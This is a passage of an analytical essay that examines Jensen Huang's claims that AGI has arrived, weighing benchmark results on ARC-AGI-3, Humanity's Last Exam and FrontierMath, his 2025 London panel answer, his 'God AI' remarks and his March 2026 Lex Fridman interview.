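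In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. The scores were this low because the models left most levels unfinished, not because the formula is harsh. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many moves as the human baseline, so a model that finished every level on its last permitted move would have scored 4%, eight times Opus 4.6's score. Scores had barely changed two months later, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

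This is strong evidence that AI still fell short of the weak reading on some tests when Huang said we had achieved AGI. Some of these models could pass a bar exam, but none could learn a puzzle game that several members of the public had learned in one sitting without instructions.

The gap then closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two sets of runs in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. In the higher-scoring runs, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but once a model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

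Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports even higher scores from December:

| Model | Standard software | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. With the standard software, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. With the developer's features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long sessions so that they still fit. OpenAI had argued for this setup in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Even if these settings had tripled the scores of the March 2026 models, the best would still have scored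 under 2%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the 99.9% score that OpenAI had advertised. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what we think we are testing. Burnell and colleagues would assess a whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably suspect another contortion.

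The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with ordinary people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking two moves earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. The memory features also contain no tips about the games, unlike the specialized software that outside researchers had built around a few of the public games in the spring. With that software, Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another, so the researchers' ingenuity accounted for much of the gain.

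The AI cost more than the human players. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. At Stanford, Huang had imagined spending up to $1,000 for an AI to think about one problem, so he might consider $340 a good price.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its games are small and predictable, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike real life. They also do not test whether a player remembers anything the following week, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in 2025.

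Some newer evidence about learning comes from a single board game. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that the research group Epoch AI had models play the game ten times. Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first to improve substantially from one attempt to the next, by almost as much as people do. This is an advance on starting afresh each time, but it is much less than remembering a year's meetings, as an office worker does. An AI can also improve as much as a person while still playing worse. Settling the weak reading would require giving a current model the complete set of tasks that GPT-5 took, or carrying out the Google DeepMind experiment.

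### Tests that experts find hard

The strong reading covers difficult tests as well as easy ones, and the most difficult have also fallen quickly.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote in their own fields, from classics to chemistry. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, when the best model scored 8% without tools. In March 2026 OpenAI reported about 59% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which could use tools such as web search. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools. Part of the rise since January 2025 is due to the use of tools.

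FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a new best of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

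| Benchmark | At launch | March 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | About 59%, with tools | 74.2%, with tools |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 38% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 0.50% | 100% with memory features, 81.2% with standard software |

These figures show that AI did not meet the strong reading in March 2026, because 38% and 0.50% do not count as doing well. It is less clear whether AI met it in December. A score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam might count as doing well, and it may understate what the AI knows. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse checked a sample of the exam's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers.

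But *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) describes another test, based on a card game in which the player fights up a tower. Leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier. They now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest. The game is a test that someone can imagine, though not the sort of exam Huang had in mind at Stanford.

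The first two benchmarks in the table are irrelevant to the weak reading. Hardly anyone could solve a single Tier 4 problem, and an ordinary person would do very badly on Humanity's Last Exam, so an AI could fail both and still be well ahead of an ordinary person. Only ARC-AGI-3 provides much evidence about ordinary abilities, and in March AI did worse on it than on the other two.

### Can an AI ever pass "every single test"?

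Test writers look for things that AI can't do. For Humanity's Last Exam, the designers put each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. The ARC Prize Foundation aims for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This is sensible, since nobody learns much from a test on which every model gets 95%. But it also means that a low score on a new test partly reflects how its designers chose the questions.

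Suppose an AI can answer 950 out of 1,000 questions, and an examiner publishes the other 50 as a new exam. The AI scores zero on it, although it knows as much as it did before. A year later a better AI can answer 45 of the 50, so the examiner looks for more questions that it gets wrong. Someone who followed only the newest exam would conclude that AI always starts out knowing nothing, and would never see it do well on every test at once.

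The ARC Prize Foundation says its series of tests measures the gap between AI and human-level AGI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If the models fail that too, they will have one more test to pass before they meet the strong reading of Huang's definition.

Whether this makes the strong reading impossible to meet depends on which list of tests we use. There are at least three candidates:

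- **Every test that existed in March 2024.** This list is long but finite, and AI could certainly do well on all of it by 2029.
- **Every test that exists on the day we check.** AI can do well on this list only if test writers have run out of tasks that it fails.
- **Every test that anyone could imagine.** No AI could ever do well on all of these, since we can imagine an exam made up of problems that have no solution.

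Apart from the phrase "that you can possibly imagine," Huang's sentence fits the first list much better than the third. That phrase suggests the third list, but he can't have meant it literally. According to Nellis, he spoke of someone making a list of tests and giving it to the computer science industry, and guessed that the industry would do well on them in five years. The list would therefore be written before the five years began. The first list also fits his remark that engineers need a specification.

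The three benchmarks in the table did not exist in March 2024, so they are not on the list if we fix it at that date. The list does include the bar exam, the SAT, the gastroenterology test and the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of colored-grid puzzles from 2019. No AI system did well on those puzzles until December 2024, when a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. AI has probably now done well on nearly all the written exams that Huang listed, and it may have done so by March 2026. But that is not "every single one", and nobody has tested a single model on the whole list.

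An AI could conceivably do well on the second list. Chollet has suggested that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This threshold avoids the problem of impossible exams because it counts only tasks that people can do. Its weakness is that nobody can prove that no such task exists. In the summer of 2026 a new puzzle game was still enough to defeat the best AI. By the end of September it wasn't, but that doesn't tell us whether someone will think of another such task.

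Fixing the list has its own drawback, because developers can then train for it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the answers and learn from the results. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one test, the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still referred to green and magenta, using the benchmark's own number-to-color code. Valerie Wirtschafter objected to much the same kind of tuning in 2023.

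Judges could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance on how to choose the tests and keeping the questions secret. They could commit to a range of abilities, a pass mark and a sample of ordinary adults, and have outsiders write the questions shortly before the test. Companies then couldn't train on the questions, and critics couldn't add harder ones after an AI had passed. The Google DeepMind protocol has most of these features. It also resembles the agreed definition and standardized tests that Huang reportedly asked for at GTC.

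## What did Huang say about AGI from mid-2024 to early 2026?

When asked about human-level AI on November 6, 2025, Huang said "we're already there" and that it didn't matter. He didn't mention a test, a definition or a deadline.

He was speaking in London at the Financial Times Future of AI Summit, on a panel with five other winners of that year's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had spent decades developing neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI. Fei-Fei Li had led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labeled images that developers used to train programs to recognize objects. Bill Dally was Nvidia's chief scientist.

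Liang and Hsiao, in *Jensen Huang and AI pioneers debate whether field is in a bubble*, date the discussion to November 5, but the organizers' description of the video, reproduced in Video Highlight's *The Minds of Modern AI*, gives November 6. Liang and Hsiao may have been thinking of the award, which King Charles III presented on November 5, according to Business Chief's *Why Did King Charles Warn Nvidia's CEO on the Risks of AI?*

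### What "there" meant

In a quick-fire round near the end of the panel, the moderator, Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times, asked each panelist how many years it would take for machine intelligence to be equivalent to that of a human, "or even a clever animal like an octopus". Neither she nor Huang used the term AGI.

According to The Singju Post's transcript, Huang began by saying that we have "enough general intelligence" to turn the technology into a huge number of useful applications in the coming years. Murgia asked whether he meant the coming year, and Huang said it was happening today. He then said that "we're already there" and that it doesn't matter, because "it's a bit of an academic question" and people will go on applying the technology to important problems as it improves. When Murgia checked that his answer was "now", Huang said "Yeah" and added, "You decide."

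Huang may have meant only that AI was already general enough to be useful, since he had just changed the subject to that. Murgia had asked about machines that equal a human, so the more obvious reading is that he thought they already did. But the first reading fits the rest of his answer better, because it would be odd to announce that machines have caught up with people and then call the matter academic. Earlier in the discussion, he had also said that making AI much more productive would take "a lot of technology" that nobody had developed yet, "irrespective of what we call it".

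Huang had used the same words six weeks before. On the investment podcast BG2, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), the investor Brad Gerstner asked whether AI revenue could grow from $100 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion by 2030. Huang said yes and added, "I would also say we're already there". He reasoned that services such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts can't work without AI, so the revenue of the giant companies behind them is already AI revenue. Gerstner had deliberately left those companies' recommendation systems out of his $100 billion. In both conversations, Huang answered a question about when AI would reach a milestone by saying it already had, using a more generous standard than the questioner's.

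Press reports made the November answer sound more like a claim about AGI than it was. Morris, in *Why Some AI Leaders Say Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2025), describes AGI as the ability of machines to think at the level of a human being. He then quotes "We are already there" before the remark about useful applications, reversing Huang's order. Pace, in *Artificial intelligence as human, experts*, describes AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a person can, and soon afterwards reports Huang's reply that we are already there, although Huang never said that AI could perform any such task.

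If Huang meant that machines equaled people, the evidence was against him. A month earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing long-term memories, something nearly everyone can do. But hardly anyone on the panel would have disagreed if he meant that AI was general enough to be widely useful.

### How the other panelists answered

The Singju Post's transcript attributes several of the other answers to the wrong people. For instance, it swaps LeCun's and Bengio's replies. The reports by Pace, Morris and PYMNTS quote enough of the same lines to show who said what.

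LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said human-level AI was "not going to be an event", because abilities would expand gradually in different domains. He thought researchers might make significant progress toward a new approach over the next five to ten years, but he expected it to take longer than people think. He had already told the panel that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would not reach human-level intelligence however far companies pushed them. "We're missing something big still," he said, as The Decoder also reports. He came close to answering no to Murgia's question about clever animals when he pointed out that no robot was nearly as smart as a cat.

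Li said that machines would surpass people in some ways and never resemble them in others, comparing them to airplanes, which fly but not like birds. Few people can recognize 22,000 kinds of object (the number of categories in ImageNet) or translate 100 languages, so in her view machines had already surpassed people in some ways. But she had also said that the most powerful language-based models fail rudimentary tests of spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive a physical space and act in it.

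Hinton openly changed the question to how long it would be before a machine always wins a debate with you. He thought this would "definitely" happen within 20 years, though "we're not there yet", and said that if you define that as AGI, we will probably have it in less than 20 years. He was the only panelist to use the term, and he used it in a conditional forecast like those Huang had made in 2023 and 2024. His threshold was much higher than Huang's, since an AI that beats most people in a debate but sometimes loses to a skilled lawyer would not meet it. Morris treats Hinton's answer as a forecast of superintelligence, which is reasonable given how hard it would be to win every time, but Hinton offered it as a possible definition of AGI.

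Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, agreed with Huang that it was the wrong question. He said Nvidia's aim was to build AI that complements people by doing what they are bad at, such as solving math olympiad problems, so that they can concentrate on being creative and empathetic. He wasn't sure that AI would ever be creative or empathetic itself.

Bengio disagreed with Dally. He saw no conceptual reason why machines couldn't eventually do "pretty much everything we can do", although they were behind in spatial and robotic skills. He said the length of task that AI could plan and carry out had grown exponentially for six years (probably a reference to METR's measurements), and that if the trend continued, AI would reach the level of an employee in about five years. But he warned that the data covered only one category of engineering tasks, and said people "should be really agnostic and not make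 big claims".

Only Huang answered "now" to the question as a whole. Morris nevertheless wrote that AI companies were generally less bullish about AGI than the panelists. He compared the panelists with people such as Elon Musk, who had said in October 2025 that his company's next model, Grok 5, had a 10% chance of achieving AGI. It is hard to call LeCun or Hinton more bullish than that. Most of the panel's apparent enthusiasm came from Huang, who was answering an easier question.

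### Useful enough to apply

Huang's answer suggests replacing the tests with a new standard, which we can call the usefulness criterion. An AI meets it if it has enough general intelligence for people to apply it to a wide range of valuable work. He did not offer this as a definition of AGI, but the only threshold he gave was enough general intelligence for useful applications.

When Huang talked about exams, AI had to do about as well as a normal person, or better than most. A useful AI only has to be worth using, so it isn't compared with a human. Huang gave an example on the technology podcast No Priors, in *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026). Hinton had predicted that AI would take over radiology within five years and hospitals would no longer need radiologists. Huang said that all radiology software now uses AI, yet the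 number of radiologists has gone up. He explained this by separating a job's task from its purpose. A radiologist's task is to study scans, but the purpose is to diagnose disease. With AI, radiologists can study more scans, so hospitals can treat more patients, earn more money and hire more radiologists.

Huang's figures may be too neat, but the example shows how an AI can be extremely useful without being equivalent to the person who uses it. Conversely, an AI could pass a bar exam and still be of limited use to a law firm because, as Huang said, reading and writing contracts is not the purpose of a lawyer.

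The usefulness criterion also has no single threshold, because different jobs need different levels of reliability. On No Priors, Huang said that consumers are delighted with an AI that works 90% of the time, whereas industrial customers care only about the 10% of cases in which it fails and need it to work 99.9999% of the time. A factory machine that makes 1,000 decisions a day would make 100 mistakes a day at 90% reliability, but only one in nearly three years at 99.9999%. A model that is useful enough for a chatbot could therefore be useless for an excavator. Huang thought that the core technology might reach 99% by itself, and that specialist companies such as Caterpillar would have to do the rest. Whether an AI has "enough general intelligence" thus depends on what it's used for, and on the panel Huang said only that there were a great many applications.

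The evidence also changes, because we learn whether a product is useful mainly from whether people keep using it or paying for it, rather than from a test. In London, Huang cited businesses that he said were doing well: Cursor, which makes a coding tool that Nvidia's own engineers use, and Abridge and OpenEvidence, which serve the healthcare industry. On No Priors, he added that he had heard OpenEvidence's gross margin was 90%, meaning that it spends about 10 cents of each dollar of revenue on delivering its product. That is fairly good evidence that someone values the product, but we can infer little from it about how general the AI is, since a narrow tool such as a calculator can also be profitable.

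There was evidence on the other side. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* cites a report that 95% of companies' AI projects had no effect on profit or loss. A No Priors host brought up a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, probably the same research, and suggested that the companies hadn't given AI enough time or reorganized their work around it. Huang agreed that large companies were the wrong place to look, because they are the slowest to adopt new technology, and said he would ask startups such as OpenEvidence and Cursor. But those startups make their money from AI, and asking them leaves out the startups that failed to make it useful and closed. A better check would be whether people who use the startups' products become more productive.

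### Where the standard came from

By May 2025, Huang was already judging AI by its value to an employer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he said he would hire an AI agent for $100,000 a year "in a heartbeat". He expected Nvidia's market to grow from the roughly $1 trillion companies spend on information technology to about $50 trillion, because AI would also do work now covered by their labor and manufacturing budgets.

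On BG2 that September, he described a cheaper AI that helps an employee instead. If a $10,000 AI made a $100,000 employee two or three times as productive, he said, he would pay for it without hesitation, and Nvidia was already doing this for everyone it employed. If the employee's work was already worth the salary, doubling their productivity would add $100,000 of value for $10,000, so the AI would be worth buying even if it could not do a single job from start to finish.

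By March 2026 he wanted people to use far more AI. On the podcast All-In, he said that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge. That is at least half the engineer's salary, compared with a tenth of the employee's salary in his September example. But he still described AI as a tool for people to use, and said on the same podcast that people would lose their jobs to somebody using AI, not to AI itself.

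This helps explain why he found Murgia's question academic. "There's not a new species on Earth," he said on BG2. "We just reinvented computing." If AI is a new kind of computer, the number of people who need it has little to do with whether it equals a human mind.

His view of what AI could do had changed too. In 2023 he had said "we can't reason yet", and at Stanford in 2024 he had said AI was bad at long thinking. On BG2 he said that reasoning, research and tool use had all arrived about a year earlier, and that "now you're a thinking AI". On No Priors he went further, saying the industry had "solved" reasoning, but he also said in that conversation that making AI work as advertised would take a great deal more effort over the next ten years.

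### "God AI"

On the No Priors episode released on January 8, 2026, Huang talked about "God AI", which he said "just doesn't exist". Nobody said "AGI" in the 76-minute episode. The hosts wished Huang a happy Hanukkah and a merry Christmas, so they probably recorded it in December, weeks after the London panel.

Huang had been telling governments not to damage open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, because startups, universities and old industrial companies depend on it. One of the hosts then described the opposite view, in which a single company builds one model that does everything and America must keep it from other countries. Huang thought this was unhelpful and too extreme.

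Huang used "God AI" to mean a system that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins, amino acids and physics "all supremely well". He calls each of these a language because AI can learn the patterns in a protein or a genome somewhat as it learns the patterns in English. He did not see "any researchers having any reasonable ability" to create such a system, and he doubted that any company believed it was close. He said it might come someday, on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale, though Tom's Hardware and No Priors' own chapter list both call God AI a myth.

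He gave little argument for such a long wait, and he was optimistic about AI in many individual fields. He predicted that biology would soon have its "ChatGPT moment", with AI that could both understand and design proteins, and he looked forward to general models of proteins and of cells. The main obstacle he mentioned was that there is much less biological data to train on than human text, and he hoped that artificial data would help. He doubted that one system would master all these fields. He expected AI companies to specialize, as people do, because nobody has time to learn everything equally well.

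Huang's meaning of "God AI" shifted as he talked. He went on to say that if God AI were coming, there would be no point in having governments, because it would be smart enough to work around any policy. Later he complained about people who think God AI will make "wrapper" companies (startups that build products on top of someone else's model) obsolete. Mastering every science, defeating governments and putting startups out of business are very different abilities. An AI that is excellent at persuasion and hacking might get around a government's rules without knowing anything about amino acids. So even if Huang was right that nobody will soon build a system that masters everything, it doesn't follow that governments can for now ignore the possibility of AI that could defeat them or put startups out of business.

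God AI is also a far higher standard than AGI under any of the usual definitions. No human being understands genomes, proteins and physics supremely well, so a machine could match people across the whole range of mental tasks without coming near it. Huang could therefore say in November that "we're already there" and in January that God AI does not exist without contradicting himself:

| Standard | What the AI must do | What Huang said |
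|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Have enough general intelligence for many valuable applications | Already there |
| Human-level breadth | Handle the kinds of mental task that people typically can | No clear answer |
| God AI | Master every field, from human language to genomes and physics | Does not exist |

AGI, as most people understand it, belongs in the middle row. In 2024 Huang told Shoven he wasn't sure about intelligence at that level because he didn't know how to specify it. We can't tell from either of his later statements whether he had changed his mind. A listener could conclude from the London panel alone that he believed human-level AI had arrived, or from the podcast alone that he believed it was centuries away.

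The two are still in some tension over whether general intelligence belongs to a single system or to many models taken together. In London Huang described AI as "systems of models", and on No Priors he said he expected those models to become more specialized. If doctors use one model, programmers another and chemists a third, the industry as a whole can be useful for almost everything even though no single model is especially general. Most definitions of AGI, including the one Huang gave at DealBook, require one system that can do all of these things.

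## What did Huang declare on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026?

Huang told Fridman that AGI had arrived. Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could do Huang's job, by which he meant starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang defended his answer with the example of an imaginary app that makes a lot of money and closes within months. He then said that AI agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

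The exchange lasts less than three and a half minutes in an interview of almost two and a half hours. It begins at 1:55:06 in the official transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, right after a conversation about video games. The episode page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jensen Huang*, lists it at 2:01:18 in the audio edition, which opens with about six minutes of sponsor messages and comments.

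### Fridman's question

Fridman began by saying that Huang had "accurately" pointed out that the AGI timeline depends on the definition, presumably thinking of the 2023 and 2024 interviews. He then proposed defining AGI as an AI system that can "essentially do your job", a definition he called "ridiculous".

Fridman immediately said that the job was to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company". Huang interrupted to ask, "A good one or a one?", and Fridman replied that it had to be worth more than a billion dollars. He reminded Huang how hard all the components were, listing innovating, finding customers, selling to them, managing, and building a team of "some agents, some humans". He then asked whether this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

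An AI meets what we can call the company criterion for AGI if it can start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. Fridman seems to have meant this as a concrete version of "your job", but it is much less demanding than running Nvidia, which was worth more than $4 trillion at the time, according to Kahn. A company that only just met the criterion would have about one four-thousandth of Nvidia's value.

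Fridman had already said "successful" when Huang interrupted to ask whether he meant it. Fridman answered with a valuation, which is easier to check than whether a company is good. Huang had said at Stanford that engineers need a specification, and Fridman's answer gave him part of one. But Fridman didn't say how long the company had to keep its value, or how much of the work the humans on the team could do.

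### Huang's answer

"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Fridman asked whether he thought an AI system like this could run a company. "Possible," Huang said. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He said it was "not out of the question" that an agent could create a web service, "some interesting little app", which a few billion people would suddenly use for 50 cents before it went out of business. He said there had been many companies like that in the internet era, and that most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could generate today. (OpenClaw is an open-source platform for running AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser.) Huang didn't know what the app would be, but he said he couldn't have predicted any of the internet companies either.

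Fridman warned that many people would get excited and think they could launch an agent and make a lot of money. Huang replied that this was already happening. He said people in China were getting their agents to look for jobs, do work and make money. He said he wouldn't be surprised if somebody created a very cute digital influencer, or an app that feeds a Tamagotchi (a virtual pet), and it became an instant success but died away after a couple of months.

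Huang made the declaration in the present tense but supported it almost entirely with claims about what might happen. He named no company that an AI had started and run, let alone one worth a billion dollars. He said only that people were sending agents out to earn money "right now", which is much less than running a large business.

Fridman had asked for a system that is "able to" do all this, so Huang's claim could be true even if no system had done it yet, but we would then need other evidence of the ability. Huang's evidence was that the websites of the internet era were simple. That supports the claim that an agent could build the website, which was probably the easiest part of the work. The people behind those companies also had to raise money, hire staff and keep the service running for millions of users.

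Saying that an AI could build such a company is also different from saying that one might do so by luck. Suppose each app that an agent launches has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a billion-dollar hit. If people launch three million of them, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. Huang would then be right that a hit was not out of the question, even though any particular agent would almost certainly fail. We wouldn't normally call that an ability to build such a company, just as we wouldn't say that someone is able to make a million dollars because they bought a lottery ticket.

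A rule that Huang had described earlier in the episode makes his example harder still. Nvidia had helped make OpenClaw more secure, and he explained that an agent can have any two of three powers at a time: access to sensitive information, running code, and communicating with the outside world. An agent running the 50-cent app alone would need to run code and deal with customers, and it would presumably see their payment details. Under Nvidia's rule, it would have to leave at least one of these to somebody else, perhaps by having a payment company handle the money.

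### What would the 50-cent app be worth?

If "a few billion people" means three billion and each pays 50 cents once, the app takes in $1.5 billion. Three billion is more than a third of everyone alive. Two billion customers would bring in exactly $1 billion, which falls short because Fridman had asked for more than a billion.

But Fridman had asked what the company was *worth*, and $1.5 billion is its revenue. A company is worth what a buyer would pay for it, which depends mainly on the profits the buyer expects in future, plus any cash the company has kept. If everyone knows that the app is about to close, buyers expect no future profits, and the company is worth roughly what it has in the bank.

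Suppose computing, payment fees and everything else cost 10 cents per customer. The company makes a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion, or 80% of its revenue, which is a far higher margin than most businesses manage. After US federal corporate tax at 21%, it has about $948 million left, which is less than Fridman's $1 billion.

Huang's app might have passed earlier, though. In the first month, investors might have valued the company at several billion dollars because they believed that customers would stay and keep paying. Investors often pay many times a company's revenue if they expect it to grow. Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to the Barron's article *Nvidia's Huang Says Human-Level AI Has Arrived. Don't Get Too Excited*, so at $4 trillion it was worth more than 18 times its revenue. At that ratio, a company would need only about $54 million in yearly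 revenue to be worth $1 billion, which would take 108 million people paying 50 cents a year rather than three billion. But investors would have to believe that the company would last, and Huang's app doesn't last.

Huang probably substituted revenue for value without noticing. He had done the same half an hour earlier, when Fridman asked whether Nvidia might one day be worth $10 trillion and Huang answered that it could reach $3 trillion in revenue. He also recalled another chief executive telling him that a chip company without its own factories could never exceed a billion dollars, again apparently meaning sales. He seems to measure a company's size by its sales, as many people who run companies do.

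### "Zero percent"

Huang then set a limit. The odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia, he said, were "zero percent".

Huang said Nvidia has 43,000 people, so he was imagining more than twice as many agents as employees and still gave them no chance. This is a little surprising, because earlier in the episode he had been enthusiastic about what he calls the agentic scaling law. An agent can create sub-agents to help it, much as Nvidia grows by hiring, and he expected this to be one of the main ways AI improves. Evidently he didn't think more agents could make up for whatever the agents of March 2026 lacked.

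He didn't say what that was, but the same episode includes a good example of what building Nvidia involved. Nvidia sold graphics chips to gamers, and it decided to add CUDA, its system for using the chips for general computing, to every chip, whether or not customers wanted it. Huang said this raised costs by 50% at a company with a gross margin of 35%. On those figures, the cost of making a chip that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50, cutting the gross profit from $35 to $2.50. Gamers wouldn't pay extra for something they didn't use. Nvidia's market value fell from perhaps $7 billion or $8 billion to about $1.5 billion, and Huang said it took a decade before Nvidia could really afford the decision. But researchers discovered CUDA on their gaming computers, and it became the foundation of Nvidia's AI business.

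At its lowest point, then, Nvidia was worth about as much as the 50-cent app takes in. A $1 billion threshold doesn't distinguish between a company partway through a ten-year plan and an app that people soon forget. Building the app wouldn't show whether an agent could have stuck with CUDA.

Near the end of the interview, Huang called intelligence "a commodity", which may explain why he could believe both that AGI had arrived and that agents couldn't build Nvidia. He said the 60 people who report to him all know more than he does in their own fields, yet he directs them. He attributed his success to other things, such as determination and a tolerance for pain. If intelligence isn't what built Nvidia, an AI could have plenty of it and still be unable to build such a company. Huang didn't make this connection himself, so it is only a guess about his thinking.

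He made a similar point about his own job in May 2026, talking with the CNBC anchor Becky Quick in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). He joked that all he does at work is type and talk, and that AI does both at a superhuman level. "I should be out of a job," he said, but he was working harder than ever. He draws the same distinction between task and purpose for radiologists.

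The "zero percent" remark therefore contradicts the way Fridman first put his definition. An AI that can "essentially do your job" should have at least some chance of building what Huang built. Huang denied that AI could do this, and affirmed only that it could produce a billion-dollar company of some kind. Even there, he covered some parts of Fridman's description much better than others:

| What Fridman asked for | What Huang said |
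|---|---|
| Doing Huang's job | "Zero percent" odds of building Nvidia |
| Innovating | An agent could create a simple app |
| Finding customers and selling to them | A few billion people might pay 50 cents |
| Managing, and building a team | Nothing |
| A successful company | Instant success, then closure |
| A value of more than $1 billion | Revenue of perhaps $1.5 billion |

Kahn overstates Huang's remark by writing that, according to Huang, OpenClaw agents could never replicate Nvidia. Huang was talking about "those agents", the kind he had just described, and made no prediction about later ones. Mashable (2026) called Huang's remark "the whole ballgame" because a viral app that soon dies is so far from what most people mean by AGI.

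TechRadar's *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* rejects the criterion, arguing that even an AI that copied Nvidia's success would not be AGI, because AGI has to apply what it knows to new situations as a person does. Kahn also says that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition, which is narrower than most. TechRadar's point about new situations is a strong objection to counting the 50-cent app, but a much weaker one against an AI that could build Nvidia, since running a chip company for 33 years requires dealing with many new situations.

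### Mistakes in the reports

In the official transcript of this exchange, "Claude", the name of Anthropic's model, is almost certainly a transcription error. The transcript has Fridman and Huang talking about "Open-Claude" and Huang saying that "a Claude" might create the web service, but it spells OpenClaw correctly elsewhere. About 20 minutes earlier, Huang had called people's agents their "claws or lobster", so he probably said "a claw" here. Barron's describes the agent in his example as based on OpenClaw, and the Lex Fridman Podcast warns that the transcript may contain errors.

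Noqta (2026) reported Huang as saying that "a model like Claude" could create the service. The slip makes it sound as if he had singled out one company's product, but OpenClaw can run on models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other reports said that Nvidia itself had achieved AGI. gentic.news' *Jensen Huang Claims NVIDIA Has 'Achieved AGI' in Lex Fridman Interview* (2026), an AI-generated article, relied on a social media post that quoted only "I think we've achieved AGI". Out of context, "we" could easily mean Nvidia. The "again" in the title of AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*, from August 2026, wrongly implies that he had said this about Nvidia in the March interview. In context, "we" must mean the AI industry or people in general, because the agents Huang was talking about don't come from Nvidia. Earlier in the episode, he had credited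 them to the developers of Claude and GPT and to the creator of OpenClaw.

Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* first says that Huang was describing an AI that could do his job and run a multi-trillion-dollar company, but later quotes him putting the odds of that at zero. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *Jensen Huang Says AGI is Here, and It Can Run Companies Too!*, presents as fact what Huang called "possible".

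The most common confusion is about whose definition it was. The full headline of Barrientos's *The Billion-Dollar Asterisk* accuses Huang of "redefining AGI to sell more chips", but the article credits the definition to Fridman. TechSpot (2026) also names Fridman as the source, but then refers to "Huang's definition". Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* similarly says that "Huang's threshold" doesn't require permanence.

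Benzinga has a point, however. Fridman chose the criterion and the billion-dollar figure, but Huang read them very leniently, deciding that the company could close after a couple of months and that revenue would count instead of value. Fridman summed up the example as achieving virality and making money from it, and didn't object that he had asked for a successful company.

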